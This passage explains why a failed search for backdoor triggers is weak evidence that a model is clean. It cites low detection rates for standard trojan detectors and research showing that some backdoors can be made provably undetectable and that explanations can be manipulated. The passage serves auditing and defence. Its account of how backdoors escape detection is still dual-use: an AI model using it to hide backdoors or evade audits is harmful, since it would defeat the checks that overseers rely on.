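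### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence than finding one. Wenger and colleagues ran four standard detectors on models whose triggers were everyday objects. Neural Cleanse flagged the right target class in only 16% of the models, activation clustering found about 10% of the poisoned images, and STRIP found 4%. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. An auditor who relied on these tools would have passed most of the models or failed to remove the trojan.

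An attacker can also try to hide a trojan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain trojans, even with full access to the weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note that this proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the same holds for modern networks. Geirhos and colleagues used synthesised pictures to show that attackers can also make explanations misleading.

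If a search finds no trigger, the auditor can report which kinds of trigger they looked for and how weak an effect they would have noticed, but not that the model is free of trojans.
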